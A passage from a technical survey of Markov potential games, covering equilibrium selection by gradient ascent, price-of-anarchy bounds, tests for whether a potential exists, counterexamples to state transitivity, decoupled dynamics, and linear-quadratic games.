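At the fully mixed equilibrium, where $x = y = 2/3$, $\Phi$ stays the same if only one hunter changes policy. If both raise their probabilities by 0.1, $\Phi$ rises by 0.03. If one raises it by 0.1 while the other lowers it by 0.1, $\Phi$ falls by 0.03. Gradient ascent therefore moves away from this equilibrium after almost any small disturbance and ends at one of the two strict equilibria.

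With small steps, projected gradient ascent reaches the stag equilibrium if $x + y$ starts above $4/3$, which happens 22% of the time when both probabilities are drawn uniformly at random. The natural gradient follows different paths and reaches the stag equilibrium from 26% of starting points, so the equilibrium depends on the algorithm as well as the starting point. Most runs end at the hare equilibrium, where each hunter gets 3 instead of 4. The hare equilibrium has the highest potential, so an algorithm that always maximized the potential would also choose it.

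The theorem does not cover equilibria that are neither strict nor fully mixed, and some games have no strict equilibrium. In the game with matching pennies in one state, no equilibrium is strict because each agent can change its choice of coin side without affecting its value.

A simulation in *Gradient play in stochastic games* shows how many outcomes a small Markov game can have. Two agents each belong to network 1 or network 2. At every step, each agent sees who is in which network and chooses one to join, with a small chance of ending up in the other. Each receives a reward of 2 if they are together in network 1, 1 if together in network 2, and 0 if apart.

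This game has 13 strict equilibria. The agents can respond to the current state, so they may agree on network 1 in some states and network 2 in others. With four states, there are $2^4 = 16$ ways to choose a common network in each state.

In the simulation, runs with different random starting policies reached different strict equilibria, each with a different total reward. Total reward, which is the potential here, rose throughout every run. A run that started close to a fully mixed equilibrium moved away from it, consistent with the theorem.

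Rewards can differ greatly between equilibria. Suppose agents end up in the wrong network 10% of the time. Each agent earns an average of 1.63 per step after the first if they all always try to join network 1, but only 0.83 if they all always try to join network 2. Both are strict equilibria, so an agent at the second cannot improve its reward by switching alone. The agents have identical interests, so conflict between them does not explain their failure to reach the better outcome.

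### Bounds on the quality of an equilibrium

The price of anarchy compares the total value of a joint policy with the highest total that any joint policy can reach. Chen and colleagues define it as

$$\frac{\sum_i J_i(\pi)}{\max_{\bar\pi}\sum_i J_i(\bar\pi)},$$

so a higher ratio is better. Both hunters hunting hare get 6 in total instead of 8, which gives a ratio of 0.75.

Chen and colleagues adapt a condition that Tim Roughgarden introduced for one-shot games. Write $W(\pi)$ for the sum of the agents' values. The condition is that for some constants $\lambda$ and $\mu$ and any two joint policies $\pi$ and $\pi^*$,

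$$\sum_i J_i(\pi_i^*, \pi_{-i}) \ge \lambda\,W(\pi^*) - \mu\,W(\pi).$$

The left-hand side adds up what each agent would get if it alone switched to its part of $\pi^*$. If $\pi$ is a Nash equilibrium, no agent gains from this switch, so the left-hand side is at most $W(\pi)$. Rearranging gives

$$W(\pi) \ge \frac{\lambda}{1+\mu}\,W(\pi^*).$$

Taking $\pi^*$ to be the best joint policy gives a lower bound on the ratio. At an $\epsilon$-Nash equilibrium, the guaranteed total falls by at most $n\epsilon/(1+\mu)$.

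In the stag hunt, let $\pi^*$ be the policy where both hunt the stag. The best constants for this comparison are $\lambda = 1.375$ and $\mu = 1.5$, which guarantee 55% of the best total. The worst equilibrium achieves 75%, so the bound holds but is loose.

Chen and colleagues present their results as the first price-of-anarchy bounds for learning in Markov potential games. The bounds cover approximate equilibria and the method in which agents take turns. A potential alone does not give useful values of $\lambda$ and $\mu$, and checking the condition directly means comparing long-run values for all pairs of joint policies. Chen and colleagues therefore give sufficient conditions on the rewards and transitions that limit how much one agent can affect the others. Etesami also cites price-of-anarchy results by Zhang and colleagues for games of fixed length in which each agent's state evolves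 separately.

The ratio also changes when a constant is added to every payoff. Adding 3 to every payoff in the prisoner's dilemma gives a total of 2 for mutual defection and 4 for mutual cooperation, a ratio of 0.5. Adding 10 instead gives totals of 16 and 18, a ratio of 0.89. The incentives, potential and equilibrium are the same in both cases.

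## Delayed effects through the state

When actions affect state transitions, an agent's policy affects which dummy terms $u_{i,s}(a_{-i})$ it receives later, and how often. This is the main way a game can have a potential in every state but no potential for the game as a whole.

### How an action affects later dummy terms

Let $W_i^{\pi}(s)$ be agent $i$'s expected discounted sum of dummy terms when play starts in state $s$. Suppose the agent takes action $b$ once in state $s$ instead of action $c$, and then returns to its usual policy. The immediate dummy term is the same either way, because it depends only on what the others do in that round. The total therefore changes by

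$$\gamma \sum_{s'} \big[\bar P_i(s' \mid s,b) - \bar P_i(s' \mid s,c)\big]\, W_i^{\pi}(s'),$$

where $\bar P_i$ is the transition probability averaged over the other agents' policies.

This expression is zero in a one-shot game, where $\gamma = 0$. It is also zero under condition C1 from the second section, because the bracket is zero when actions do not affect transitions. Otherwise, it is zero only if the two actions lead to states with the same expected $W_i$. States can differ in $W_i$ because the dummy terms differ, because the other agents behave differently there, or because one state ends the rewards.

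A non-zero change does not prove that the game has no potential, because splitting the rewards differently into $\phi_s$ and $u_{i,s}$ may give one, as with the shared bonus in the second section. Proving that no potential exists requires a test that does not depend on the split.

### Two tests for a potential over policies

*Gradient play in stochastic games* extends Monderer and Shapley's closed-path test from actions to policies. One agent changes its policy at each step of a loop, and the test adds up the changes in long-run value, each measured for the agent that changed its policy. The definition requires a potential from every starting state, so a single loop with a non-zero total from one starting state shows that the game is not a Markov potential game.

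For two agents and four steps, the total has a short formula. Let agent 1 switch from $\pi_1$ to $\pi_1'$ and agent 2 from $\pi_2$ to $\pi_2'$, after which they switch back in the same order. With $D = J_2 - J_1$, the gains sum to

$$D(\pi_1',\pi_2') - D(\pi_1',\pi_2) - D(\pi_1,\pi_2') + D(\pi_1,\pi_2).$$

This is zero for all choices of policies exactly when $D$ is a function of agent 1's policy plus a function of agent 2's policy, which is the condition for a potential from the second section. As in one-shot games, the test can therefore both prove and rule out a potential. But with infinitely many policies there are infinitely many loops to check, so the test is more useful for ruling out a potential than for proving that one exists.

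The symmetry test uses derivatives instead. Let $x$ be the probability that agent 1 gives to some action in some state, and let $y$ be a similar probability for agent 2. (When $x$ rises, the probability of another action in the same state has to fall.) If a potential exists, then $\partial J_1/\partial x = \partial\Phi/\partial x$ and $\partial J_2/\partial y = \partial\Phi/\partial y$. Differentiating the first equation by $y$ and the second by $x$ gives the same second derivative of $\Phi$, so

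$$\frac{\partial^2 J_1}{\partial x\,\partial y} = \frac{\partial^2 J_2}{\partial x\,\partial y}.$$

In words, agent 2's policy must affect the slope of agent 1's value exactly as much as agent 1's policy affects the slope of agent 2's value. This must hold at every joint policy and for every pair of agents, states and actions. One-shot matching pennies violates the condition because the two sides of the equation are 4 and −4.

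The two tests measure the same thing. If the agents change $x$ and $y$ by small amounts $h$ and $k$, the total around the loop is about $hk$ times the difference between the two second derivatives. The total around a larger loop is the integral of this difference over the rectangle it encloses. So if the derivatives are equal everywhere, every four-step loop sums to zero and a potential exists.

The closed-path test needs only the two agents' values at four joint policies, while the symmetry test needs formulas for the values but can then reveal a failure at a single point.

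### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

*Gradient play in stochastic games* applies the closed-path test to a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The payoffs, taken from the first section's table, are −1 each if both agents cooperate, −2 each if both defect, and 0 for a lone defector, whose partner gets −3. The state records whether both agents cooperated at the previous step, with 1 if they did and 2 otherwise. In the general version, this record is wrong with probability $\epsilon$ (here a noise level, not an equilibrium gap). For now, the noise is zero, and play starts in state 1.

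The payoffs are the same in both states, so the potential and dummy terms in that table apply to both.

The loop uses three policies: always defect, always cooperate, and cooperate conditionally, which means cooperating in state 1 and defecting in state 2. The loop starts with agent 1 always defecting and agent 2 cooperating conditionally. At the first step, agent 1 gets 0 and agent 2 gets −3. The state then changes to 2, and both defect forever.

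1. Agent 1 switches to conditional cooperation. Both agents now cooperate forever, and agent 1's value changes from $-2\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ to $-1/(1-\gamma)$.
2. Agent 2 switches to unconditional cooperation. Play never leaves state 1, so nothing changes.
3. Agent 1 goes back to always defecting. It now gets 0 at every step, because agent 2 keeps cooperating.
4. Agent 2 goes back to conditional cooperation. It still gets −3 at the first step, but then −2 instead of −3 at every later step.

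The table gives each gain and splits it into the change in the discounted sum of $\phi$ and the change in the deviating agent's sum of dummy terms.

| Step | Gain | Gain at $\gamma = 0.9$ | From $\phi$ | From dummy terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Agent 1 starts to cooperate conditionally | $(2\gamma-1)/(1-\gamma)$ | 8 | −19 | 27 |
| 2. Agent 2 starts to cooperate always | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3. Agent 1 returns to defecting | $1/(1-\gamma)$ | 10 | 10 | 0 |
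| 4. Agent 2 returns to conditional cooperation | $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Total | $3\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ | 27 | 0 | 27 |

The total is positive for every $\gamma > 0$, so the game has no potential. At $\gamma = 0$ the total is zero, as it should be for a one-shot potential game, so the failure comes entirely from delayed effects.

All 27 units come from the first step. When agent 1 stops defecting, the state stays at 1, and from the second step onwards agent 2 keeps cooperating instead of defecting. Agent 1's dummy term is then −1 instead of −4 at every later step, which adds a discounted total of $3\gamma/(1-\gamma)$. Unlike in a one-shot game, agent 1 can influence whether agent 2 cooperates, because agent 2's policy responds to a state that agent 1 helps to determine.

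*Gradient play in stochastic games* states that all four gains are positive, but the second is zero and the first is positive only if $\gamma$ exceeds 1/2. The error does not affect the conclusion, which depends only on the sum of the gains.

Noise weakens the effect but does not remove it. With $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the four gains are about 3.0, −3.2, 6.8 and 8.1, which sum to 14.7. If $\epsilon = 1/2$, the record is random and the agents' actions no longer affect the state, so condition C1 holds and the game has a potential.

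A simpler test for ruling out a potential is to check whether the Markov game lacks a deterministic equilibrium, since a game without one cannot have a potential. That test is inconclusive here because both agents always defecting is a deterministic equilibrium, in which neither can gain by deviating. The loop is therefore needed to show that this game has no potential.

### Constant rewards and conflict over the state

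In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the dummy terms change because the other agent behaves differently in different states. Leonardos and colleagues give an example in which the dummy terms themselves differ between states and no action affects immediate rewards.

The game has two agents, A and B, and two states, 0 and 1. In state 0, A receives 2 and B receives nothing. In state 1, B receives 2 and A receives nothing. At each step, both agents choose 0 or 1. The state stays the same if their choices match and switches if they differ, so the next state is the exclusive-or of the current state and the two actions.

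Within each state, this is a trivial potential game. No agent can change its immediate reward, so $\phi = 0$ works and the whole reward is a dummy term. In the long run, however, A wants to be in state 0 and B wants to be in state 1. In state 0, A therefore wants the choices to match and B wants them to differ. In state 1, A wants them to differ and B wants them to match. The agents are therefore playing matching pennies over which state comes next.

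The game has no deterministic equilibrium, and therefore no potential. In such an equilibrium, A's action in each state would be fixed, so B would always choose the action that makes state 1 come next. Starting from state 0, A would receive 2 once and then nothing. But B's action in state 0 would also be fixed, so A could match it and stay in state 0 forever. With $\gamma = 0.9$, this would raise A's value from 2 to 20, so A would have a reason to deviate.

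We can also see this from a loop. Suppose both agents always play 0 in state 1, so that play stays there once it arrives, and they change only their actions in state 0. If both play 0 there, A's value from state 0 is 20 and B's is 0. When B switches to 1, play leaves for state 1 after the first step, and B gains 18. When A also switches to 1, the choices match again and A gains 18. B and then A switch back to 0, each gaining another 18. The four gains add up to 72, or $8\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ in general. The corresponding total in ordinary matching pennies is 8, so the delayed effects multiply it by $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$.

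The agents' rewards add up to 2 at every step, so any gain for one is a loss for the other. When both randomise evenly in each state, neither can change the next state's equal odds of being 0 or 1 by deviating alone, so this is an equilibrium. Inspecting only the immediate rewards would reveal no interaction between the agents.

### Agents with broadly similar interests

The potential can disappear even without a conflict over states. In another example from Leonardos and colleagues, the agents play a version of the battle of the sexes, where both want to coordinate but disagree on how. Play starts in state $s_0$. If both agents choose action 0, they stay there and play again. After any other joint action, they move to state $s_1$, where they receive zero reward from then on.

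| A's action, B's action | Payoffs in $s_0$ | $\phi$ | A's dummy term | B's dummy term | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 5, 2 | 4 | 1 | −2 | $s_0$ |
| 0, 1 | −1, −2 | 0 | −1 | −2 | $s_1$ |
| 1, 0 | −5, −4 | −6 | 1 | 2 | $s_1$ |
| 1, 1 | 1, 4 | 2 | −1 | 2 | $s_1$ |

In a single round, A prefers that both players choose action 0, while B prefers that both choose action 1. In the long run, both prefer coordinating on action 0 if they are patient enough. With $\gamma = 0.9$, always playing 0 is worth 50 to A and 20 to B, while coordinating on 1 is worth 1 to A and 4 to B.

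Let $p$ and $q$ be the probabilities that A and B play 0 in $s_0$. Play continues there with probability $pq$, so the expected discounted number of rounds is $1/(1-\gamma pq)$, and agent $i$'s value is

$$V_i(p,q) = \frac{\phi(p,q)}{1-\gamma pq} + \frac{u_i}{1-\gamma pq},$$

where $u_A = 2q - 1$ depends only on B's policy and $u_B = 2 - 4p$ only on A's. The first fraction is the same for both agents and could be part of a potential. In the second, the numerator is a proper dummy term, but the denominator contains both policies. By changing $p$, agent A changes how many times it collects $u_A$.

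Suppose both agents start by playing 0, with $\gamma = 0.9$. A switches to 1, and its value falls by 55, from 50 to −5. B then switches to 1 and gains 8. A returns to 0 and loses 2, and B returns to 0 and gains 22. These changes sum to −27, or $-3\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ in general. A's first switch ends a stream of dummy terms of 1 per round, which lowers its value by 9. B's last switch prolongs a stream of −2 per round, which lowers its value by 18. The remaining changes come from $\phi$ and cancel.

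The symmetry test finds the problem even when the agents almost never stay in $s_0$. Multiplying out the payoffs gives

$$V_A = \frac{1 - 2p - 6q + 12pq}{1-\gamma pq}, \qquad V_B = \frac{4 - 6p - 8q + 12pq}{1-\gamma pq}.$$

For small $p$ and $q$, dividing by $1-\gamma pq$ is nearly the same as multiplying by $1 + \gamma pq$. At $p = q = 0$, the second derivative with respect to $p$ and $q$ is therefore $12 + \gamma$ for A and $12 + 4\gamma$ for B. The two derivatives are equal only if $\gamma = 0$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, they are 12.9 and 15.6.

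A small change to the payoffs shows why the tests must include randomised policies. If B receives an extra 3 whenever A plays 0, $\phi$ stays the same, because B cannot influence this extra payoff within a round. Both agents now receive 5 when both play 0, and the gains around the same loop become −55, 8, −2 and 49, which sum to zero. This loop covers every deterministic joint policy, because the agents have no choice in $s_1$. But if the agents move between never playing 0 and playing it half the time, the gains sum to about 0.44, so the modified game still has no potential. Checking only deterministic policies would be enough in a one-shot game, but here it would wrongly suggest that a potential exists.

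Leonardos and colleagues regard the original game as potential-like even though it has no exact potential. They show that it has an ordinal potential, a weaker property covered in a later section.

### A proposed repair: state transitivity

The sufficient conditions in the second section avoid these problems by severely restricting the game. In *Stochastic Potential Games*, Mguni (2020) set out to extend one-shot potentials to Markov games without such restrictions. The paper centers on a dual decision problem, in which a single planner chooses the joint action in each state and receives $\phi(s,a)$ as a reward, with the same transitions as in the game. If the planner's optimal policy were always an equilibrium of the game, anyone who knew $\phi$ could find an equilibrium by solving an ordinary Markov decision process. By contrast, finding an equilibrium in stationary policies is computationally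 intractable for general Markov games.

Mguni, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning in Nonzero-Sum Stochastic Games with Potentials*, develop this idea for continuous states and actions. They object that condition C1 removes all planning from the game and that C2 leaves too little room for strategic interaction. In their place, they require a potential in every state together with a condition called state transitivity:

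$$r_i(s,a) - r_i(s',a) = \phi(s,a) - \phi(s',a)$$

for every agent $i$, every two states $s$ and $s'$, and every joint action $a$. A change of state must affect all agents' rewards equally if the joint action stays the same. Their main theorem says that such a game has a deterministic equilibrium and that solving the dual problem finds it.

Rearranging the condition shows what it adds. The difference $r_i(s,a) - \phi(s,a)$ has to be the same in every state, and since $\phi$ is a one-shot potential, this difference is agent $i$'s dummy term. The rewards therefore have the form

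$$r_i(s,a) = \phi(s,a) + u_i(a_{-i}),$$

with a dummy term that no longer depends on the state. This excludes the exclusive-or game, where moving from state 0 to state 1 lowers A's reward by 2 and raises B's by 2.

But the other agents' actions can still depend on the state, so agent $i$ can influence its later dummy terms if it can steer the game towards states where the others act in a way that suits it. The repeated prisoner's dilemma has this structure. Its rewards are the same in both states, so both sides of the state transitivity equation are zero, but its loop of deviations sums to 27. *Gradient play in stochastic games* notes in a footnote that this game satisfies the conditions in Mguni's earlier paper, and that some of the propositions there therefore need more consideration.

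The prisoner's dilemma shows that the discounted sum of $\phi$ is not a potential, but the theorem could still be right about the solution of the dual problem. In this game, the planner would make both agents defect at every step, which is an equilibrium.

The argument for the theorem has a gap that appears only when more than one step remains. Mguni and colleagues describe their proof as an induction based on dynamic programming. With one step left, changes in $\phi$ match each agent's gain from changing its action. With two steps left, agent $i$ also cares about the next state $s'$, where it will receive $\phi(s',a^*(s')) + u_i(a^*_{-i}(s'))$ if the agents follow the planner's choice $a^*$. State transitivity compares two states under the same joint action, but the planner usually chooses different actions in different states. The dummy term $u_i$ can therefore vary between next states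 and make agent $i$ prefer a different one than the planner does.

State transitivity is also more restrictive than it looks. It fails in a navigation task that Mguni and colleagues give as an example of a game that satisfies it. In this task, each agent tries to reach a common destination while keeping its distance from the others. Suppose the destination is at 0 on a line, agent 1 is at 1, and agent 2 is at 2. Moving agent 1 to 3 leaves the distance between the agents unchanged, so agent 2's reward stays the same. But agent 1's squared distance from the destination rises from 1 to 9, so its own reward falls. State transitivity requires a change of state to affect both agents' rewards equally.

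The paper's learning method, SPot-AC, estimates $\phi$ from sampled rewards and then trains the agents to maximise its discounted sum. In a small routing game based on Braess's paradox, where adding a road can make everyone slower, the average gain from deviating was about 0.008 after training with SPot-AC, compared with 0.012 for independent Q-learning and between 0.023 and 0.139 for the other four methods. These results suggest that SPot-AC found a near-equilibrium in that game. They cannot support the theorem in general, because maximising $\phi$ may give an equilibrium in one game and not in another. Mguni and colleagues also designed their larger routing games so that playing an equilibrium gives every agent a high return, which reduces the conflict between a common objective and individual incentives.

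### A counterexample to the dual problem

Fardno and Zahedi (2024), in *Beyond Theorems*, construct a game that satisfies state transitivity but in which the solution of the dual problem is not an equilibrium. The state $s$ and both agents' actions are numbers between 0 and 1. Agent 1 chooses the next state directly, so $s' = a_1$. The rewards are

$$r_1 = s - (s-a_2)^2 - \frac{4}{2-a_2}, \qquad r_2 = s - (s-a_2)^2.$$

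The potential in each state is $\phi = s - (s-a_2)^2$. Agent 2's reward equals $\phi$, and agent 1's reward is $\phi$ plus the dummy term $-4/(2-a_2)$. Agent 1's action does not appear in either reward, so changing it changes neither $r_1$ nor $\phi$. The dummy term depends on agent 2's action but not on the state, so state transitivity holds. The rewards are also bounded and smooth, as the theorem requires.

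The dual problem has a unique optimal policy, $a_1 = 1$ and $a_2 = s$. Setting $a_2 = s$ avoids the squared penalty and leaves a reward of $s$, and setting $a_1 = 1$ makes the state as high as possible.

Now let agent 2 follow its part of this policy while agent 1 considers a deviation. Since $a_2 = s$, agent 1's reward in state $s$ is

$$s - \frac{4}{2-s}.$$

Its derivative is $1 - 4/(2-s)^2$, which is zero at $s = 0$ and negative for every higher $s$. Agent 1 therefore does best when the state is as low as possible. A higher state raises the common part of its reward but also makes agent 2 choose a higher action, which lowers agent 1's reward by more than the common part adds.

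| Agent 1's action | Later states | $\phi$ per step | Agent 1's dummy term | Agent 1's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (planner's choice) | 1 | 1 | −4 | −3 |
| 0 (deviation) | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 |

Starting from $s = 0$ with $\gamma = 0.9$, the planner's policy gives agent 1 a value of −29, because it receives −2 at the first step and −3 at every later one. If agent 1 always plays 0 instead, its value is −20. This deviation raises agent 1's value by 9 but lowers the discounted sum of $\phi$, the supposed potential, by 9, whereas a true potential would also rise by 9. The difference of 18 comes from the improvement in the dummy terms.

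The game does have a deterministic equilibrium, in which agent 1 always plays 0 and agent 2 plays $a_2 = s$. Agent 2's action never affects the next state, so matching the current state is its best choice whatever agent 1 does. This equilibrium is not a local optimum of the dual problem, although Mguni and colleagues also assert that every equilibrium is one. If agent 1 played 0.01 instead of 0, the later states would be 0.01 and the discounted sum of $\phi$ would rise from 0 to 0.09.

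Fardno and Zahedi therefore refute the claim that solving the dual problem gives an equilibrium, which is the theoretical basis for SPot-AC. The proof that SPot-AC tolerates small errors in estimating $\phi$ does not rescue the claim, because it bounds the error in the dual problem's value, not the gain from deviating. In this game, even an agent trained on the exact $\phi$ would learn the policy that loses it 9. Mguni and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply or correction, but the counterexample is simple enough to check by hand.

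Their counterexample leaves open whether state transitivity at least guarantees a deterministic equilibrium. In finite games it does not, which we can show by adding a third agent, C, to the exclusive-or game. A and B still determine the next state by matching or not matching, while C chooses 0 or 1 without affecting it. All three agents receive a reward of 1 if C's choice equals the number of the current state. A receives an extra 2 whenever C plays 0, and B receives an extra 2 whenever C plays 1. These extra rewards depend only on C's action, so they are dummy terms for A and B, and state transitivity holds.

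C always does best by matching the state. A then receives 3 in state 0 and 1 in state 1, while B receives 1 in state 0 and 3 in state 1. These rewards are those of the original conflict over states with 1 added to each, so the game again has no deterministic equilibrium.

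## Dependence on other agents' states and observations

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, agent 1 could influence agent 2's later actions only because agent 2 could observe the state. Whether a game has a potential therefore depends on what the agents can observe, as well as on the rewards and transitions.

### Separate states and local policies

Suppose the state has one part for each agent, $s = (s_1, \dots, s_n)$. The game has decoupled dynamics if each agent's next state depends only on its own current state and action:

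$$P(s' \mid s,a) = \prod_{i} P_i(s_i' \mid s_i, a_i).$$

A local policy $\pi_i(a_i \mid s_i)$ depends only on the agent's own state, but rewards can depend on all agents' states and actions. For example, a delivery robot might control only its own position but earn less when other robots serve the same street.

*Gradient play in stochastic games* states that a game with decoupled dynamics and local policies is a Markov potential game if every agent's reward has the form

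$$r_i(s,a) = \phi(s,a) + \psi_i(s_{-i}, a_{-i}).$$

The paper calls the proof straightforward and omits it. It takes three steps:

1. Every other agent $j$ chooses its action from $s_j$ alone, and its next state depends only on $s_j$ and $a_j$. By induction over time, the probabilities of the other agents' future states and actions depend on their own starting states and policies, but not on $\pi_i$.
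2. The term $\psi_i$ involves only those states and actions, so agent $i$ cannot change its expected discounted sum. This sum is a dummy term.
3. The rest of agent $i$'s value is the expected discounted sum of $\phi$, which is the same for all agents and is therefore a potential.

The condition on rewards is stronger than having a one-shot potential in every state, because $\psi_i$ cannot depend on agent $i$'s own state. Suppose agent 1 receives $s_1 a_2$, where $s_1$ and $a_2$ are each 0 or 1, and agent 2 always receives 0. Neither agent's action affects its own immediate reward, so $\phi = 0$ is a one-shot potential in every state. But agent 1 gains by moving to state 1 only if agent 2 plays 1. Since agent 2 is indifferent between its policies, a potential could not depend on agent 2's policy, but agent 1's gain does, so no potential exists even with local policies.

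The proof also allows a shared state that no agent can influence, such as the weather, and policies may respond to it. Condition C1 from the second section is the special case in which the agents have no states of their own.

### An agent that copies another

The result fails if policies can depend on other agents' states, even when the rewards and transitions stay the same. A two-stage game shows this. Agent 1 first sets its own state to 0 or 1. Agent 2 then chooses $a \in \{0, 1\}$, and the game ends. Agent 1 receives $a$, and agent 2 always receives 0.

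If agent 2 cannot see agent 1's state, agent 1 has no influence over $a$. Neither agent can change its own value, so any constant function is a potential.

If agent 2 can see the state, it can copy the state. The loop below starts with agent 1 choosing 0 and agent 2 always playing 0.

| Step | Effect on the agent that changes its policy | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Agent 1 switches to 1 | Agent 2 still plays 0 | 0 |
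| 2. Agent 2 starts to copy | It receives 0 either way | 0 |
| 3. Agent 1 returns to 0 | Agent 2 copies the 0 | $-\gamma$ |
| 4. Agent 2 returns to always playing 0 | It receives 0 either way | 0 |

The gains sum to $-\gamma$, so the game has no potential of any form. The factor $\gamma$ appears because agent 1 receives its reward one step after setting its state.

Noise in agent 2's observation of the state weakens the effect. If agent 2 misreads the state with probability $q$, the total becomes $-\gamma(1-2q)$, which is −0.72 for $\gamma = 0.9$ and $q = 0.1$. The game has a potential again only at $q = 1/2$, when the observation carries no information.

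This game still has a deterministic equilibrium, in which agent 1 chooses 1 and agent 2 copies it. Independent policy gradient also converges, because agent 2's gradient is always zero. Its policy never changes, so agent 1 faces an ordinary single-agent decision problem. A potential is sufficient for convergence, but this example shows that it is not necessary.

The potentials proposed for Yan and Liu's merging model and Fox and colleagues' road network fail for the same reason. They would hold if the agents ignored each other's states.

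### Equilibria among local policies

Limiting what agents observe also changes which joint policies are equilibria, because a game's equilibria depend on which policies the agents may use, as Plank and Zhang (2026) point out in *Learning Distributed Equilibria in Linear-Quadratic Stochastic Differential Games*. Suppose agent 1's state becomes 0 or 1 with equal probability whatever it does, and agent 2 receives a reward of 1 at the next step for naming that state. With $\gamma = 0.9$, guessing is worth 0.45 and naming the state after observing it is worth 0.9. Guessing is an equilibrium if agent 2 has only local policies, but agent 2 would gain 0.45 if it could observe agent 1's state.

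Barring agents from using each other's states is reasonable for radio transmitters that cannot observe each other's battery levels, but less reasonable for vehicles on a road. In *Markov Games with Decoupled Dynamics*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) call this restriction a major limitation of their model, because real agents may use their neighbours' states.

In return, the restriction makes the quality of equilibria easier to bound. The fourth section described a price-of-anarchy condition that compares long-run values for all pairs of joint policies. For games of fixed length with decoupled dynamics and local policies, Zhang and colleagues need to compare only one-step rewards. Let $v(s,a)$ be the total reward at one step. If

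$$\sum_i r_i\big((s_i^*, s_{-i}), (a_i^*, a_{-i})\big) \ge \lambda\, v(s^*,a^*) - \mu\, v(s,a)$$

for all states and joint actions, then every equilibrium achieves at least $\lambda/(1+\mu)$ of the best total.

The proof relies on the agents' independence. When agent $i$ switches to its part of the best joint policy, the others' states follow the same distribution as before. One can therefore combine agent $i$'s path under the best joint policy with the others' paths under the equilibrium and average the one-step inequality over both.

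It is not enough for the equilibria of each step to be good when taken separately. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which two agents each choose A or B once, which puts them in state X or Y for the next two steps. Both agents receive the same rewards:

| Choices | First reward | Second reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both A | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| One A, one B | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Both B | 2 | 2 | 4 |

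With the first reward alone, the worst equilibrium is worth half as much as the best outcome. With the second reward alone, the only equilibrium is the best outcome. But in the whole game, both agents choosing A with probability 3/4 is an equilibrium worth 1.75, only 7/16 of the best total.

Zhang and colleagues also give a learning method for games with a potential. Each agent repeatedly shifts a fraction of its probability towards the action that currently looks best. The number of samples grows as $1/\epsilon^4$ and polynomially in the number of agents. It also depends on the smallest probability with which an agent visits any of its *own* states at any step. Requiring a lower bound on this probability is far less demanding than requiring one for joint states, whose number grows exponentially with the number of agents.

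Etesami describes earlier work on separately evolving states that does not assume a potential. For general rewards, that work bounds only a weaker, weighted form of Nash regret.

### Linear-quadratic games

In a linear-quadratic game, the state is a vector of real numbers that changes linearly with the agents' actions, and each agent minimises a quadratic loss. Engineers use these games to model vehicles and power grids. In *On Linear Quadratic Potential Games*, Hosseinirad, Salizzoni and colleagues (2023) work out how the existence of a potential depends on the information policies use.

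Their sharpest result covers two agents and a state that is a single number:

$$x_{t+1} = a x_t + b^1 u_t^1 + b^2 u_t^2.$$

Agent $i$'s loss is the sum of $Q_t^i x_t^2$ and a quadratic function of both actions, with coefficients $R_{11}^i$ and $R_{22}^i$ on the squared actions and $R_{12}^i$ on their product. Under an open-loop policy, each agent fixes its sequence of actions in advance. Under full-state feedback, each agent chooses a multiplier for each step, and its action is that multiplier times the current state. The table gives the conditions for a potential from the second action onwards.

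| Part of the loss | Open loop | Full-state feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty on the next state | Same for both agents | Same for both agents |
| Product of the two actions | Same for both agents | Same for both agents |
| Each squared action | Can differ | Same for both agents |

For both kinds of policy, the condition at the first action is only that $Q_1^i b^1 b^2 + R_{12}^i$ be the same for both agents. This is weaker than the condition at later actions because neither agent has yet influenced the state the other responds to.

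With full-state feedback, the agents must therefore have almost identical losses. In particular, agent 1's loss must penalize agent 2's effort as much as agent 2's loss does. Hosseinirad and colleagues use this result to correct two earlier papers, which had claimed a potential for feedback games where each agent's loss penalizes only that agent's own effort.

An example with a feedback loop shows why effort matters. The state starts at 1, and agent 1 either leaves it there or brings it to 0. At the next step, agent 2 either does nothing or cancels whatever remains. Each agent's reward is reduced by its effort, which is the square of its own action, and by a penalty on the state that is the same for both agents.

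Initially, neither agent acts. Agent 1 then brings the state to 0. Agent 2 adopts the cancelling policy, which requires no effort because there is nothing to cancel. When agent 1 goes back to leaving the state at 1, agent 2 exerts an effort of 1 to cancel it. Agent 2 then returns to doing nothing, which reduces its effort by 1. The changes in the state penalty and in agent 1's effort sum to zero, so the total gain around the loop is 1. With an open-loop action, agent 2's effort would rise by 1 when it started and fall by 1 when it stopped, so the total would be zero.

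Hosseinirad and colleagues do not prove an equally sharp result for states with several dimensions. They expect the conditions to remain about as strict, except under some particular dynamics.

The conditions are much weaker if the agents' dynamics are decoupled and each agent's action is a multiple of its own state. It is then enough for the losses of every pair of agents to have matching coefficients on the product of the two agents' states and on the product of their actions. Agents can differ in how they weight their own state, their own action and any terms that involve only other agents. Vehicles that try to hold a formation meet these conditions if both vehicles in each pair give the same weight to the distance between them. Yan and Liu's merging model needs the same symmetry.

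Hosseinirad and colleagues also claim that every such game has a Nash equilibrium, namely the joint policy that minimises the potential. But their conditions do not ensure that the potential has a minimum. Suppose two agents start at positions 1 and 2, and each moves once, to $p$ and $q$. Their losses are

$$(p+2q)^2 + (p-1)^2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad (2p+q)^2 + (q-2)^2.$$

Both losses contain the term $4pq$, so the game meets the conditions. Agent 1's best response requires $p + q = 1/2$ and agent 2's requires $p + q = 1$, so the game has no equilibrium. Apart from a constant, its potential is $2(p+q)^2 - 2p - 4q$, which falls without limit if $q$ rises and $p$ falls by the same amount. Plank and Zhang avoid this problem by assuming that the potential is convex, which is always true if each agent's loss penalises its squared distances from the others.

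In some of these potential games, each agent can find its best policy while ignoring the others. This happens when policies multiply each agent's own state by a number, the agents aim for a state of zero, and the average product of any two agents' states starts at zero. That average then stays at zero. With these policies and targets, the agents interact only if their starting states are correlated.

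Where they do interact, Hosseinirad and colleagues show that gradient descent reaches a stationary point, but that point is not guaranteed to be an equilibrium. Stationary points and equilibria are equivalent for tabular policies, but this equivalence does not hold in this setting.

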